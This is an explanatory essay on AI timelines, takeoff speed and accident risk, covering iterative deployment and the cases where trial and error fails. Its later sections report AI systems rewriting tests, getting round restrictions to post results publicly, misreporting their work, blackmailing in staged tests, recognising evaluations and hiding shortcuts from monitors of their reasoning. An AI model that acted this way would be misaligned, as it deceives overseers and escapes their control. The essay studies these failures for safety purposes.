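# AI timelines, takeoff speed and accident risk: which path to advanced AI is safer?

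## What do timelines, takeoff speed and accident risk mean, and how did the dispute begin?

An AI timeline is the time from now until AI can do most of the work of AI research. Takeoff is the period from that point until AI is far beyond human researchers, and the shorter it is, the faster the takeoff. Researchers, company executives and forecasters disagree about which combination of timeline and takeoff speed makes a catastrophic accident least likely. Some think a slow takeoff is safer because developers can find and fix faults in weaker systems before building stronger ones. Others worry more about reaching takeoff before anyone knows how to make very capable systems safe. They also argue that a slow takeoff gives rival companies more time to pressure one another into releasing unsafe models.

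As of December 2026, several forecasters expect AI to take over most AI research within about two years. If they are right, the pace of development that companies and governments choose now will largely determine how much preparation happens before takeoff, and may affect how long takeoff lasts.

### Timelines and takeoff

If AI systems can do most of the work of AI research, from proposing experiments to running them and interpreting the results, by December 2028, then the timeline counted from December 2026 is two years. Older writing usually counts to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI describes as AI "generally smarter than humans". Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, wrote in the first post of her Substack newsletter that experts use "AGI" so differently that the term confuses more than it clarifies. She prefers "human-level AI", partly because its vagueness makes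 people ask "human-level at what?" For this dispute, the useful answer is AI research, because an AI that can do that work can speed up its own improvement.

A "short" timeline has no fixed length. *Not all short timelines are created equal* reports that a decade ago people argued over whether AGI was more than a century away or might come in as little as twenty years, while now even people relatively sceptical of catastrophe often expect it in five or ten years. A claim about "shorter timelines" therefore needs a baseline. Cutting thirty years to twenty differs from cutting four to two, and the arguments for one may not apply to the other.

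In an essay for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord gave an early definition of takeoff as the time between the first AI near human level and one that far exceeds human abilities in almost all areas. A fast takeoff takes months, weeks or days, and a slow one takes years or decades. They also offered another endpoint, a world in which AI does almost all economically productive work. That could come much later, if only because factories take time to build, so two people who disagree about takeoff speed may just have different endpoints in mind.

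The phrase "slow takeoff" misleads in a more basic way, because it sounds like a prediction that advanced AI is far off. "Slow" describes how long takeoff lasts once it starts, so a takeoff that runs from 2028 to 2036 is slow even though it starts soon. *Not all short timelines are created equal* suggests that many people who worry little about catastrophe expect AGI very soon, followed by a long period before AI transforms the real world. The dates below are invented to show the difference between when takeoff starts and how long it lasts.

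| | Slow takeoff (years) | Fast takeoff (months or less) |
|---|---|---|
| **Short timeline** | Starts in 2028, ends in 2036 | Starts in January 2028, ends by April 2028 |
| **Long timeline** | Starts in 2050, ends in 2058 | Starts in January 2050, ends by April 2050 |

The table leaves out whether progress during takeoff is smooth. Hadshar and Lintz, in *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* (2023), treat that as a separate matter. A continuous takeoff has no large sudden jumps in ability. Imagine two takeoffs of five years each: in one, systems improve a little every few months, and in the other, four quiet years end with a single training run that delivers most of the gain in a week. Both are slow, but only the steady one is continuous. (A six-month takeoff made of many small steps would be fast and continuous.)

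They argue that jumps matter because abilities can suddenly outpace existing safety methods and regulation. Developers may also need each generation of AI to help make the next one safe, as with GPT-5 helping to align GPT-6, and a big enough jump prevents this even when timelines are long.

A company also can't choose freely among the options in the table. It can hurry or wait, but a reader replying to Hadshar and Lintz pointed out that it can't simply choose a slow takeoff, because takeoff speed depends mostly on the technology. The person who answered conceded this, and added that the important actors probably have more direct control over timelines than over takeoff speed.

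### Alignment, accidents and misuse

Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. Suppose a programmer tells a coding agent to make a program pass its tests. The agent could fix the program, or it could rewrite the tests so that everything passes, which would satisfy the instruction but defeat its purpose. OpenAI cites the move from the first version of GPT-3 to InstructGPT and ChatGPT as an early example of making models more aligned and easier to steer. In this debate, "the technical problem" means aligning far more capable systems, including ones whose work people can no longer check unaided.

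Accident risk is the chance of catastrophe from an AI system that acts in ways its developers did not intend. For example, a research agent might, without being asked, copy itself onto outside servers so that nobody can switch it off before it finishes its task, and then go on acquiring money and computing power. Misuse risk is the chance of catastrophe from people who deliberately use AI to do harm, such as a group that gets a perfectly obedient model to help design a pathogen. OpenAI names misuse and "drastic accidents" as separate dangers. It says things could go badly wrong through a misaligned superintelligence or through an autocratic regime with a decisive lead in superintelligence.

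Accidents and misuse can overlap. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the journalist Connie Loizos in January 2023 that his short-term worry was an "accidental misuse case". A commenter beneath *Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety* (2023) gave the example of someone stealing a model from OpenAI and running it recklessly. OpenAI could reasonably call that misuse, but the catastrophe for everyone else would come from misalignment. A path to advanced AI that leaves a system badly aligned therefore also makes it more dangerous if stolen.

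### How the dispute began

Before the present argument began, Cotton-Barratt and Ord thought a slow takeoff was more likely to end well than a fast one, mainly because safety researchers would by then know what kind of system they were dealing with, and because public concern might bring in perhaps hundreds of times as much safety work as had been done before. They concluded that people should try to push the world towards a slow takeoff but aim their own safety research at a fast one, since so little other work would get done in that case. Which path is safer is therefore a separate question from where effort counts most. The dispute involving Altman is about safety, while Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) discusses where effort counts most for timelines, which it calls "leverage".

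The further claim that AI should come sooner did not follow from any of this, but it was already circulating by 2022, when Katja Grace's *Let's think about slowing down AI*, published by AI Impacts, listed it among the reasons people might give against slowing down. One version of the argument was that fast work on capabilities might make progress smoother, and another was that speeding up now might force later progress to be slower. A third was that safety work is perhaps best done just before dangerous systems arrive, so developers should get close to them and then stop.

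Altman presented the idea as a two-by-two matrix in the January interview. When Loizos asked how far away AGI was, he said the question got harder as AGI got closer. He then described short or long timelines "until the AGI takeoff era begins" and slow or fast takeoff. He said a short timeline with a slow takeoff was the safest combination and the one he expected. One reader of the transcript called this the biggest surprise in the interview. The reader could see why someone eager for the benefits of AGI would call short timelines "better", but thought "safer" needed an explanation.

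In February 2023, Sam Altman argued in a footnote to *Planning for AGI and beyond*, an essay he wrote for OpenAI, that shorter timelines seem more amenable to coordination. He wrote that they also seem more likely to lead to a slower takeoff, because there is less of a compute overhang (computing power that is available but not yet used for AI). A slower takeoff would leave more time to adapt and to learn by experiment how to solve the safety problem. The footnote begins "Many of us think", so it is not quite an official company position. The body of the essay adds a less often quoted caveat that even if the transition starts slowly, OpenAI expects it to go "pretty quickly in the final stages". Such a takeoff could last for years and still leave very little time at the end, when the systems are most capable.

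Many readers distrusted the reasoning. One commenter on LessWrong, an online forum where much of the argument about AI risk takes place, suspected Altman of rationalising what he had wanted to do anyway, and thought that ChatGPT had sped up the race between companies and made coordination worse. A year later, *Sam Altman's chip ambitions undercut OpenAI's safety* argued that his plans to vastly expand chip supply were hard to reconcile with a worry about overhang. These criticisms of Altman are fair, but they don't show whether the claim is true. Hadshar and Lintz, who did not work at OpenAI or share Altman's incentives, did not fully accept the case but found it stronger than they had expected.

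*Are short timelines actually bad?*, a LessWrong post from early 2023, before OpenAI released GPT-4, began as a response to another statement by Altman. The post's author was surprised that the question had received so little serious discussion, since nearly everyone they talked to in the field seemed to think the answer was yes. The author's arguments for acceleration were the chance to avoid or delay a race with China, a smoother takeoff, and the good luck that the leading companies at the time took safety fairly seriously and might set an example. The author argued against it that a lot of safety research takes years, because results build on earlier results, and doesn't need powerful models. They added that models at the level of GPT-3 were already good enough for experiments on deception, and that the young field of technical safety, growing at 28% a year, needed time.

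The verdict looks odd at first. The author would have slowed AI progress on the spot, was unsure about stopping it for five years, would probably not have gone back to prevent the founding of OpenAI and its rival DeepMind, and tentatively agreed with Altman that short timelines with slow takeoff were safest. These fit together because the author believed that takeoff had already begun, so that slowing down in 2023 meant stretching takeoff out. (By the stricter measure, AI doing most of the work of AI research, it had not begun.)

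Beneath the post, a commenter wrote out the main causes and effects in a few lines. Four of the claims bear on accidents:

- shorter timelines → technical problem still unsolved at takeoff → **more** accident risk
- shorter timelines → slower takeoff
- slower takeoff → more time to find and fix faults by iteration → **less** accident risk
- slower takeoff → more race pressure to release unsafe models → **more** accident risk

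Race pressure here means the commercial or geopolitical incentive to release a system, or build the next one, before anyone knows it is safe. The commenter also thought shorter timelines reduce misuse risk, but did not say why.

Altman had asserted two of these links, that shorter timelines slow takeoff and that a slower takeoff gives time to learn. The commenter accepted both but still chose the opposite corner of the table, "tentatively" calling long timelines with fast takeoff the safest combination, because most of the risk, in the commenter's estimate, came from the unsolved technical problem and race pressure. The arrows show the direction of each effect but not its size. Any of them could also be wrong independently of the others: early safety research might prove useless once stronger systems arrive, hurrying might not slow takeoff, developers might have years to fix faults and still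 fail, or competition might make companies more careful.

Neither side chose long timelines with slow takeoff, though it looks like the obvious choice. Hadshar and Lintz concede that in the abstract it is safer than Altman's quadrant, short timelines with slow takeoff, because it offers as much time during takeoff and more before it. The case for short timelines depends on the claim that waiting makes a slow takeoff less likely. Anyone who rejects that claim need not choose between time before takeoff and time during it, though someone as worried about race pressure as the commenter might still want takeoff to be over quickly.

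Someone replying to the commenter proposed two more arrows. A slower takeoff might produce warning shots, which are visible but limited failures that persuade companies and governments to take the larger danger seriously. Better governance would then ease the pressure to rush. Shorter timelines might also make China less likely to have the leading AI companies, which would ease the pressure too. The commenter agreed that warning shots would have this effect but did not expect the gain in governance to outweigh the extra time for competition, and was not confident about this. The commenter also thought American companies were several years ahead of China's, a much bigger lead than they had over each other, and so worried more about companies racing than about nations.

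Another reader pointed out that the argument for hurrying to make takeoff smoother favours faster progress only to the extent that the progress comes from greater spending. Someone could therefore accept the argument and still want AI companies to publish less of their research.

The reply about warning shots had also included doubts about the terms themselves. The China argument seems important if the baseline is thirty years but much less so if it is ten. The value of slowing takeoff depends on which part of the curve one slows. A delay just before systems become very dangerous seems worth much more than an earlier one, and according to the reply, the recent investment in language models affected the earlier part. The commenter agreed on that point.

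## How could a slow takeoff let developers find and fix faults in time?

Altman and the LessWrong commenter both accepted that a slower takeoff gives developers more time to find and fix faults. Under this iteration argument, developers build a system somewhat stronger than the last one, test it, release it, watch for faults, correct them, and then build the next. If this process works, nobody has to make a very powerful system safe at the first attempt, because each new system differs only a little from one that people have already used for a while.

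### What has to go right

Take the coding agent that rewrites a program's tests instead of fixing the program. Before this can make later agents safer, five things have to happen:

- The fault has to show. If the agent cheats once in a million tasks, a trial of 10,000 tasks has about a 1% chance of revealing it, while customers who give it 500 million tasks a week will run into it about 500 times.
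- Someone has to recognise it as a fault. A manager who sees only that the tests pass will take the cheating for good work.
- People have to survive it. Here the cost is a broken program, but an agent with the same habit that ran a chemical plant might switch off an alarm instead of dealing with the leak.
- The developers have to correct it before they build the next system.
- The correction has to work on later systems too. Training that cures this agent might fail on a successor built in a different way.

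Smaller steps help because a slightly stronger agent can usually do only slightly more damage than the last one, and because old corrections are more likely to work on something similar. Extra time between steps gives rare faults longer to turn up, and gives developers longer to work out the cause. A company that releases a model every three months would cross a six-month takeoff in two large steps and a six-year takeoff in 24 small ones. It could also take fewer steps and spend longer on each. (More time may not help with faults that a system hides.)

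Some faults show up only after a technology has been used both widely and for a long time. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for side effects that people can see only once a technology has reached a certain scale and enough time has passed. Emotional dependence on a chatbot might be one. Developers could miss it in a long trial with a hundred users or in a week of use by a hundred million.

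### How small risks add up

Developing AI in small steps can reduce the risk of catastrophe if developers learn from each step, but the small steps alone don't make it safer. Suppose that going from today's systems to vastly superhuman ones in one step carries a 30% risk of catastrophe. Ten steps with a 3.5% risk each also carry a total risk of about 30%. But if developers learn enough from each step to cut the risk of the next by a fifth, the total falls to about 15%.

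In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) follows the philosopher Nick Bostrom in separating two sources of danger. State hazard is the danger of having a model of a given ability in the world, and it builds up with every month of use. Step hazard is the danger of training a stronger model, and it depends on how much ability increases, not how quickly. A slower takeoff therefore adds months of state hazard and leaves step hazard unchanged, unless developers use the time to make their systems safer.

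The extra months of a slow takeoff can add a lot of risk. Gan calculates that a constant hazard of 1% a month gives about an 11% chance of catastrophe over a year. At that rate, an eighteen-month takeoff would carry a risk of about 16%, and an eight-year takeoff 62%. Even if developers halved the monthly hazard every year, the eight-year figure would still be 21%. Supporters of a slow takeoff therefore need to show both that developers would fix some faults and that the hazard on the fast path would be well above 1% a month, because developers there would have had so little time to fix anything.

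A slow takeoff may well be safer. Gan's main scenario uses a worked example from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which puts the risk of losing control of AI at 75% over an eighteen-month takeoff at full speed. That averages nearly 8% a month, and an eight-year takeoff at 21% looks very good by comparison. But the 75% is a judgement, and nobody has measured such a hazard. Gan also assumes, as the iteration argument requires, that safety knowledge gained from one model protects people from every later one, though that knowledge may lose some of its value along the way.

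### OpenAI's version of the loop

In the 2023 essay with Altman's footnote about short timelines, OpenAI wrote that it wanted to release weaker systems first to minimise "one shot to get it right" scenarios. It calls this approach iterative deployment. It said it would change its plans significantly if the balance of benefits and harms from release shifted.

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, from 2025, argues that if AGI arrives in one sudden jump, a company can only practise for it, by treating today's systems with more caution than their abilities seem to deserve. If AGI is instead one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one. OpenAI wrote that it expected a jump when it held back its language model GPT-2, but now expects a series.

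Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, disputed this history. He argued that OpenAI was already iterating when it released GPT-2 gradually, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*. If he is right, iteration doesn't require a company to release its best model widely or quickly, and someone can favour it while wanting much more caution about each release.

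OpenAI wrote in the 2025 document that lessons from earlier models, or from models trained by other methods, are "useful but not definitive" for later ones. It also said that if a model's risks became unacceptable, it might test the model only in secure settings, restrict it to trusted users, or release tools the AI had made but not the AI itself.

OpenAI restated its principles in April 2026. Euronews (2026) quoted a passage saying that society needs to contend with "each successive level of AI capability" and work out the best way forward together. In *Our principles*, OpenAI also expected AI's emergent behaviour to become "increasingly difficult to predict". That is a good reason for developers to watch systems in use, since predictions on paper will miss more, and to rely less on lessons from the previous system.

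Later in the year the company put more weight on safeguards before release. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described new safeguards that would guide the pace of development. The paper followed a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and early evidence that OpenAI's forthcoming Astra model might reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability on OpenAI's own scale. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, sets out safeguards for three stages. Researchers keep new models in sandboxes (closed test environments), the company tests alignment and monitors behaviour closely when its staff start using a model, and it adds protections against misuse and misalignment when the public gets access. In 2023 OpenAI had written mostly about learning from public release, but by the end of 2026 it was trying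 to complete at least one round of finding and fixing faults before release.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented example of the loop is from April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version praised users and agreed with them far too readily, which researchers call sycophancy.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the sycophancy to an update that combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One change trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. In its early assessment, OpenAI thought the combined changes had weakened the main training signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

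OpenAI's automated tests of the update generally gave good results, and the small number of users who then tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers inside the company said the model felt slightly off, although they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but the company had no specific test for it before release. OpenAI released the update because of the good results, despite the testers' impressions.

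The trial with users was a particularly bad check on this fault because it measured whether people liked the model's answers, and the fault was that those answers were tailored too much to please them.

The fault was easy to see once the update was public. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) described ChatGPT uncritically praising almost any idea, and users reported that it supported delusions and destructive plans. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites a Bloomberg report that ChatGPT supplied affirmations celebrating hunger to a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for them. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

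The correction took about five days from the start of the release:

| Date | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | Began releasing the update |
| Friday 25 April | Finished releasing it |
| Sunday 27 April | Concluded that the model was misbehaving, and late that night changed its standing instructions to limit the harm |
| Monday 28 April | Began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours |

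This is evidence for the iteration argument. Within days, wide use exposed a fault that OpenAI's checks had failed to stop, and the company removed it. OpenAI then started adding tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also committed to blocking a launch over problems such as deception, even when the metrics look good, and to giving expert testers' impressions more weight.

This case gives less reason to expect developers to fix faults before release. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) that it was concerning to see the company deploy a model whose goals so clearly differed from the ones it wanted. Some testers had noticed before release that something was wrong, so a longer schedule would have helped only if OpenAI had used the time to follow up on their doubts.

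OpenAI made the correction quickly by going back to the old model, an unusually easy fix that is much faster than working out how to train a new model without the fault. A company can do this only while the old model is still good enough for its customers and the new one has done nothing irreversible. During a takeoff, going back might mean giving up a system that does most of the company's research.

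### A trial inside the company in 2026

In 2026 OpenAI repeated the loop with far fewer users. It had trained a model to work alone for very long periods, and the model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the results of limited, monitored use by the company's own staff.

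Earlier models had usually stopped when they met a restriction. The new one often kept trying and sometimes found a way round it. In one case it posted results on a public website despite instructions to share them only inside the company. OpenAI also found that actions that each looked acceptable could together lead to something nobody would have approved. Its existing tests had missed this behaviour, and safeguards that judged actions one at a time were not enough to stop it.

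OpenAI paused access to the model and turned the incidents into new tests. It trained the model to remember its instructions better during long tasks, and built a monitor that follows the model's whole series of actions and can halt the work. Then it re-ran a small set of the situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more unwanted actions than the old ones, and OpenAI judged those they missed to be low in severity. It gave staff limited access again, and several weeks later it had seen no serious attempt to get round the safeguards.

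Finding and fixing faults went better this time than in 2025, because the company found the faults while few people had access. There is less evidence that the fix worked. OpenAI notes that the model may not repeat an action when someone re-runs the same situation, and several weeks is a short time for a model whose faults appear in long tasks.

Even this small trial had an effect that OpenAI couldn't undo. It quickly withdrew the results the model had posted publicly, but other people working on the same benchmark had already seen them, and a string of record-setting entries built on the method. Nobody was harmed, but if the information had been dangerous, those few hours of exposure could have been a disaster.

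Testing sometimes catches a fault in time for the developer to act on it before release. In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release a new model, according to the Otago Daily Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (2026). *AI Development and Testing, and Humans* (2026), a commentator's summary, identifies it as GPT-6.1 Astra. The model was more capable than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, but was less honest about what it had and hadn't done, and pressed ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI had already described similar unauthorised actions in July, along with training to reduce them, yet the new model still did worse than the one before. Knowing about a fault and having tests for it therefore doesn't guarantee that the next system will be free of it.

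### Learning by waiting and learning by use

Economists have asked how quickly society should adopt a technology that might turn out to be harmful. The answer depends heavily on whether people learn about the harm by waiting or by using the technology.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that people learn about a new technology's risk as time passes. In their model, each of an economy's many sectors can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may or may not lead to a disaster. If a disaster happens, it does damage in every sector that uses the new technology, and some of those sectors can't switch back. The damage grows with the technology's abilities. Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one will ever happen.

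In the version behind their numerical example, a sector should switch when

N − O > μλη × [O/(ρ − g) + (δ − 1)N/(ρ − G)]

N and O are the sector's output with the new and the old technology, so the left side is what the sector gains now by switching. On the right, μ is the current probability that a disaster is coming, λ is the rate at which it would arrive, and η is the chance that the sector can't switch back. Their product is the yearly risk of getting trapped. The bracket is the resulting loss, which is all the old output the sector could have had plus the amount by which damage exceeds the new output. δ is the damage as a multiple of the new output. The old technology grows at rate g and the new one at G, and society discounts the future at rate ρ.

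Acemoglu and Lensman start by assuming a 20% chance that a disaster is coming, an average wait of 20 years if it is, and a 50% chance that a sector can't switch back to the old technology. Damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. If the old technology grows at 2% a year and the new one at 2.6%, full adoption takes about 40 years. If the new technology grows at 3.8%, full adoption takes almost 60 years.

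Their formula shows why the process is so slow. Twenty years without a disaster lower the probability that one is coming only from 20% to about 8%. At 2.6% growth, no sector should switch for roughly the first eighteen years, partly because the new technology starts out no better than the old one. At 3.8%, the first sectors should switch after about nine years, but the last ones should wait longer. Faster growth means that a late disaster would do more damage, and it also makes a short delay cost little compared with the enormous future benefits. (If damage is smaller than the new technology's output, gradual adoption is still best, but faster growth then speeds it up.)

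Private firms would move too quickly in this model, because they bear only part of the damage.

Acemoglu and Lensman's model assumes that society learns as much about a technology that nobody uses as about one that everybody uses. They chose this assumption for simplicity and suggest experiments with early adoption as future work. The economist Joshua Gans (2025) questions the assumption in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*. He calls learning that doesn't depend on use "lab learning" and compares it with learning by doing, in which only real use reveals the harm.

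Gans's model has two periods. In each, adopting the technology brings a benefit and, if the technology is harmful, damage that exceeds the benefit. The more people adopt it in the first period, the more likely they are to discover the harm before the second, and if everyone adopts it, they are certain to discover it.

Suppose full adoption brings a benefit of 1 per period, the possible damage is 4, and society values the second period at 90% of the first. Without any chance to learn, society should adopt if the probability of harm is below 25%. If use reveals the harm and adoption is reversible, immediate full adoption is worthwhile up to about 39%. Society accepts an expected loss in the first period because it can stop if harm appears and continue if it doesn't. The table gives the best level of first-period adoption under different assumptions. The lab column assumes a laboratory has a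 50% chance of finding any harm by the second period.

| Probability of harm | No learning | Learning by use, reversible | Learning by use, irreversible | Lab learning, irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100% | 100% | 69% | 0% |
| 26% | 0% | 100% | 47% | 0% |
| 35% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

(The figures follow from Gans's payoff expressions. Two of the solved formulas in the January 2024 draft contain algebra errors.)

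When adoption is irreversible, learning by use makes an optimist more careful and a mild pessimist bolder. At 20%, society should hold back from full adoption in case the technology turns out to be harmful and can't be withdrawn. At 26%, society should adopt a technology it would otherwise have rejected, to learn whether it is harmful. If a good enough laboratory is available, society should wait for its results.

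The right model depends on the kind of accident. GPT-4o's flattery is close to Gans's reversible case, because users exposed a fault that testing had missed and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. Gans was thinking of harms such as job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks, and doesn't claim that people should adopt a technology to find out whether it causes human extinction. If the possible damage is 1,000 times the benefit, the same payoffs justify adoption only when the probability of harm is below about 0.2%, even if adoption is reversible.

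A research agent that copies itself onto outside servers and can't be switched off fits Acemoglu and Lensman's model better, provided that researchers can learn about the danger in a sandbox. They had misuse in mind more than accidents, and they acknowledge that their assumption that people can weigh damage against output at a constant rate may fail for extinction. But their main reason for going slowly, that waiting is valuable when a mistake is permanent and the evidence will arrive anyway, also applies to accidents. The hardest accident to prepare for is one that is irreversible and can't be detected before real use, because developers then learn nothing by waiting and could cause the catastrophe by trying the system out.

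A limited trial is a middle course between releasing a system to everyone and holding it back. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose that a regulator first decide whether a system can be released immediately or needs such a trial, and then use the results of any trial to decide whether to release or withdraw it. OpenAI's internal trial in 2026 followed much the same order, except that the company made both decisions itself.

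Koh and Sanguanmoo model a regulator and a company that knows more than the regulator and doesn't bear all the harm its technology might cause. In their model, people learn both from scaling up the technology and from the passage of time. They prove that the regulator can guarantee the best worst-case result, whatever the company privately learns, by setting an adaptive speed limit. This limit caps how far the technology can advance in each period and changes as evidence comes in. If the company chooses to go slower than the limit, perhaps to see whether bad news arrives, society does at least as well.

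A speed limit of this kind resembles a deliberately slow and continuous takeoff, in which developers take small steps and have time to learn after each one. But Koh and Sanguanmoo's model includes only one company, so no competitor can overtake it while it waits.

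## When does trial and error fail to make AI safe?

Trial and error can make AI safe only if its faults show and people recognise, survive and correct them. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), the alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that if this method is enough to align AI, humanity probably survives, because people already use it in most technical fields and are good at it. He concludes that the worlds in which AI kills everyone are mostly those in which the method fails, and he thinks safety work should concentrate on them.

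To take invented numbers, suppose there is a 70% chance that trial and error works for AI, leaving a 2% risk of catastrophe, and a 30% chance that it fails, leaving a 60% risk. The total risk is about 19%, and more than nine-tenths of it comes from the cases where trial and error fails. If a slower takeoff halved the 2%, the total would hardly change. If it instead raised the chance that trial and error works to 80%, the total would fall to about 14%. A slow takeoff is therefore most valuable if the extra time can make trial and error work where it would otherwise fail.

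None of this shows how likely failure is. In a reply to a critic, Wentworth put the probability close to 1 for anyone who relies on trial and error to align AGI.

The critic had objected that trial and error can work more or less well, rather than simply working or failing, and that humanity may survive if it works well enough. A technique that fixes some faults and hides others could still provide the last improvement developers need. Wentworth answered that ordinary business already supplies a lot of trial and error, since customers complain, engineers fix bugs and companies pay people to find more. He thought it very unlikely that this would be almost enough and that a little more would make the difference. The critic thought such cases were quite possible. A training method might work only after a lot of research, or people who found its failures early might have time to invent a better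 one.

They were arguing about which research is worth doing, but the same disagreement applies to takeoff speed. A slower takeoff adds rounds of trial and error. If near misses are rare, the extra rounds will seldom change the outcome, and if they are common, a few more years could decide it. How much the rounds are worth also depends on why trial and error fails. These are the main reasons Wentworth gives, with the effect of a slower takeoff on each:

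| Why trial and error fails | Does a slower takeoff help? |
|---|---|
| Ability jumps suddenly | Yes, if progress is also continuous |
| A system behaves well only to deceive | Not by itself |
| Training hides faults | Not by itself, and more training can make it worse |
| Nobody knows what to look for | Sometimes, if the harm appears before takeoff ends |
| Nobody can measure the goal | A little, by leaving more time to improve the measures |

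### Sudden jumps and the first critical try

If AI ability jumps suddenly, the first system after the jump has to be safe on the first attempt, because its developers have experience only with much weaker systems. A slow takeoff avoids this problem only if progress is also continuous.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, argues that people have to get alignment right on the "first critical try", the first time a system is powerful enough for a failure to be fatal. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, agreed with this in a 2022 response to Yudkowsky, but disagreed that nobody can learn anything from experiments and failures before then. Researchers can reproduce alignment failures on a small scale, for example by training a model to deceive and checking whether their methods catch it. They can also study how models work internally and work on unanswered theoretical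 questions.

Christiano concluded that the critical try makes the problem vastly harder for institutions, but has a much smaller effect on the science. When a bridge collapses, its builders have to find out why before anyone will pay them for another. But an AI company with weak alignment methods may still have a product that sells well, and nothing forces it to solve the problem before it builds the next system. Researchers also can't tell from small experiments which ones resemble the real danger.

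That seems right, and it makes how much researchers learn less dependent on takeoff speed. They can run many of these experiments before takeoff begins, and a company can go through a long takeoff without running any of them.

### Systems that recognise tests

A system might behave well only because misbehaviour would get it retrained or shut down. Heavy use will eventually expose an agent that cheats at random, even in one task out of a million, but an agent that cheats only when it is sure nobody is watching could complete 500 million monitored tasks without cheating. More monitored trials don't help, so a slower takeoff is useful here only if researchers use the time to check in other ways, such as examining the model's internal workings.

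A system can deceive testers in this way only if it can tell a test from real use, which models could sometimes do in 2025. Anthropic had reported that its model Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail a fictional user in a staged office scenario. *I’m Afraid I Can’t Let You Do That* describes similar tests by Scale, a company that supplies data and testing to AI developers. Scale's researchers gave models emails revealing that a colleague was having an affair and that the fictional company planned to replace the AI. They first named the company "TechCorp", and in its written reasoning Claude immediately identified the scenario as a test. Opus 4 still recognised the test after Scale changed all the names. Its reasoning stopped mentioning a test only after the researchers had spent several more rounds adding dull emails, such as IT tickets, and making the incriminating ones subtler.

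In Anthropic's version, the instructions told the model to consider whether it was in a test, and 65% of the time it wrote that it thought it was. That figure may be high because the instruction itself is a hint. But Scale's final scenario may have been less convincing than it looked, since a model can recognise a test without writing that down.

Google's Gemini 4 Argon, from October 2026, recognises tests much more often than earlier Gemini models. In *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a commentary on Google's safety report, Zvi Mowshowitz found mixed evidence on whether this changes the model's behaviour. In one case Argon considered hijacking a compiler, a program that turns source code into runnable software. It decided against this, as the testers wanted, but the reason it gave was that researchers would find out and it would become "a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper".

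*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), Google's own account, reports that Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it to do so. This is good news, but it would be stronger evidence if Argon were worse at recognising when it is being tested.

### Training that hides faults

Faults can also disappear from view even when no system is trying to deceive anyone. Wentworth imagines a software executive who pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The developers soon discover that they can stop the program from reporting its errors. The dashboard then shows fewer errors, but customers have the same problems as before, and nobody fixes the faults because nobody sees them.

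Wentworth thinks reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has the same effect on AI. In RLHF, people rate a model's answers and developers train the model to earn higher ratings. This removes some faults that the raters notice, but it also favours answers whose faults they overlook. He called RLHF "uniquely terrible" for this reason. Humanity has survived even though large organisations hide problems from themselves all the time, but he argues that this is because, with twentieth-century technology, it was hard for any hidden problem to kill everyone.

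Current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers monitor this text for signs of misbehaviour. Dragan and Popa describe a similar result at Google, which accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to a model's written reasoning during training. A coding agent takes a shortcut when, for example, it rewrites the tests instead of fixing the program. Shortcuts that the model discussed in its reasoning fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who counted only the shortcuts in the written reasoning would have thought the penalty had worked.

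Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. The company also avoids training directly against its monitors, according to a passage Mowshowitz quotes from its safety report.

Those precautions may not be enough. In *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* (CoT stands for "chain of thought", a model's written reasoning), researchers trained language models on toy tasks and penalised only their final output. A model penalised for mentioning in its output that it had cheated also stopped mentioning the cheating in its reasoning. Mowshowitz suspects that such indirect pressure is one reason monitoring is getting harder. Argon can often evade monitoring of its reasoning when it has a motive to, but it then performs worse on hard tasks.

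With better detectors, training can remove faults instead of hiding them. In *HACKTRACE* (2026), a small coding model earned reward when its code passed the visible tests and lost reward when a detector flagged the code as cheating. One detector relied on the words in the code. The model learned to write cheats with few comments, and after 240 training steps, 339 of its 344 cheats got past the detector. Cheating had climbed back to 46% of passing attempts, and the detector usually gave honest code higher suspicion scores than cheats.

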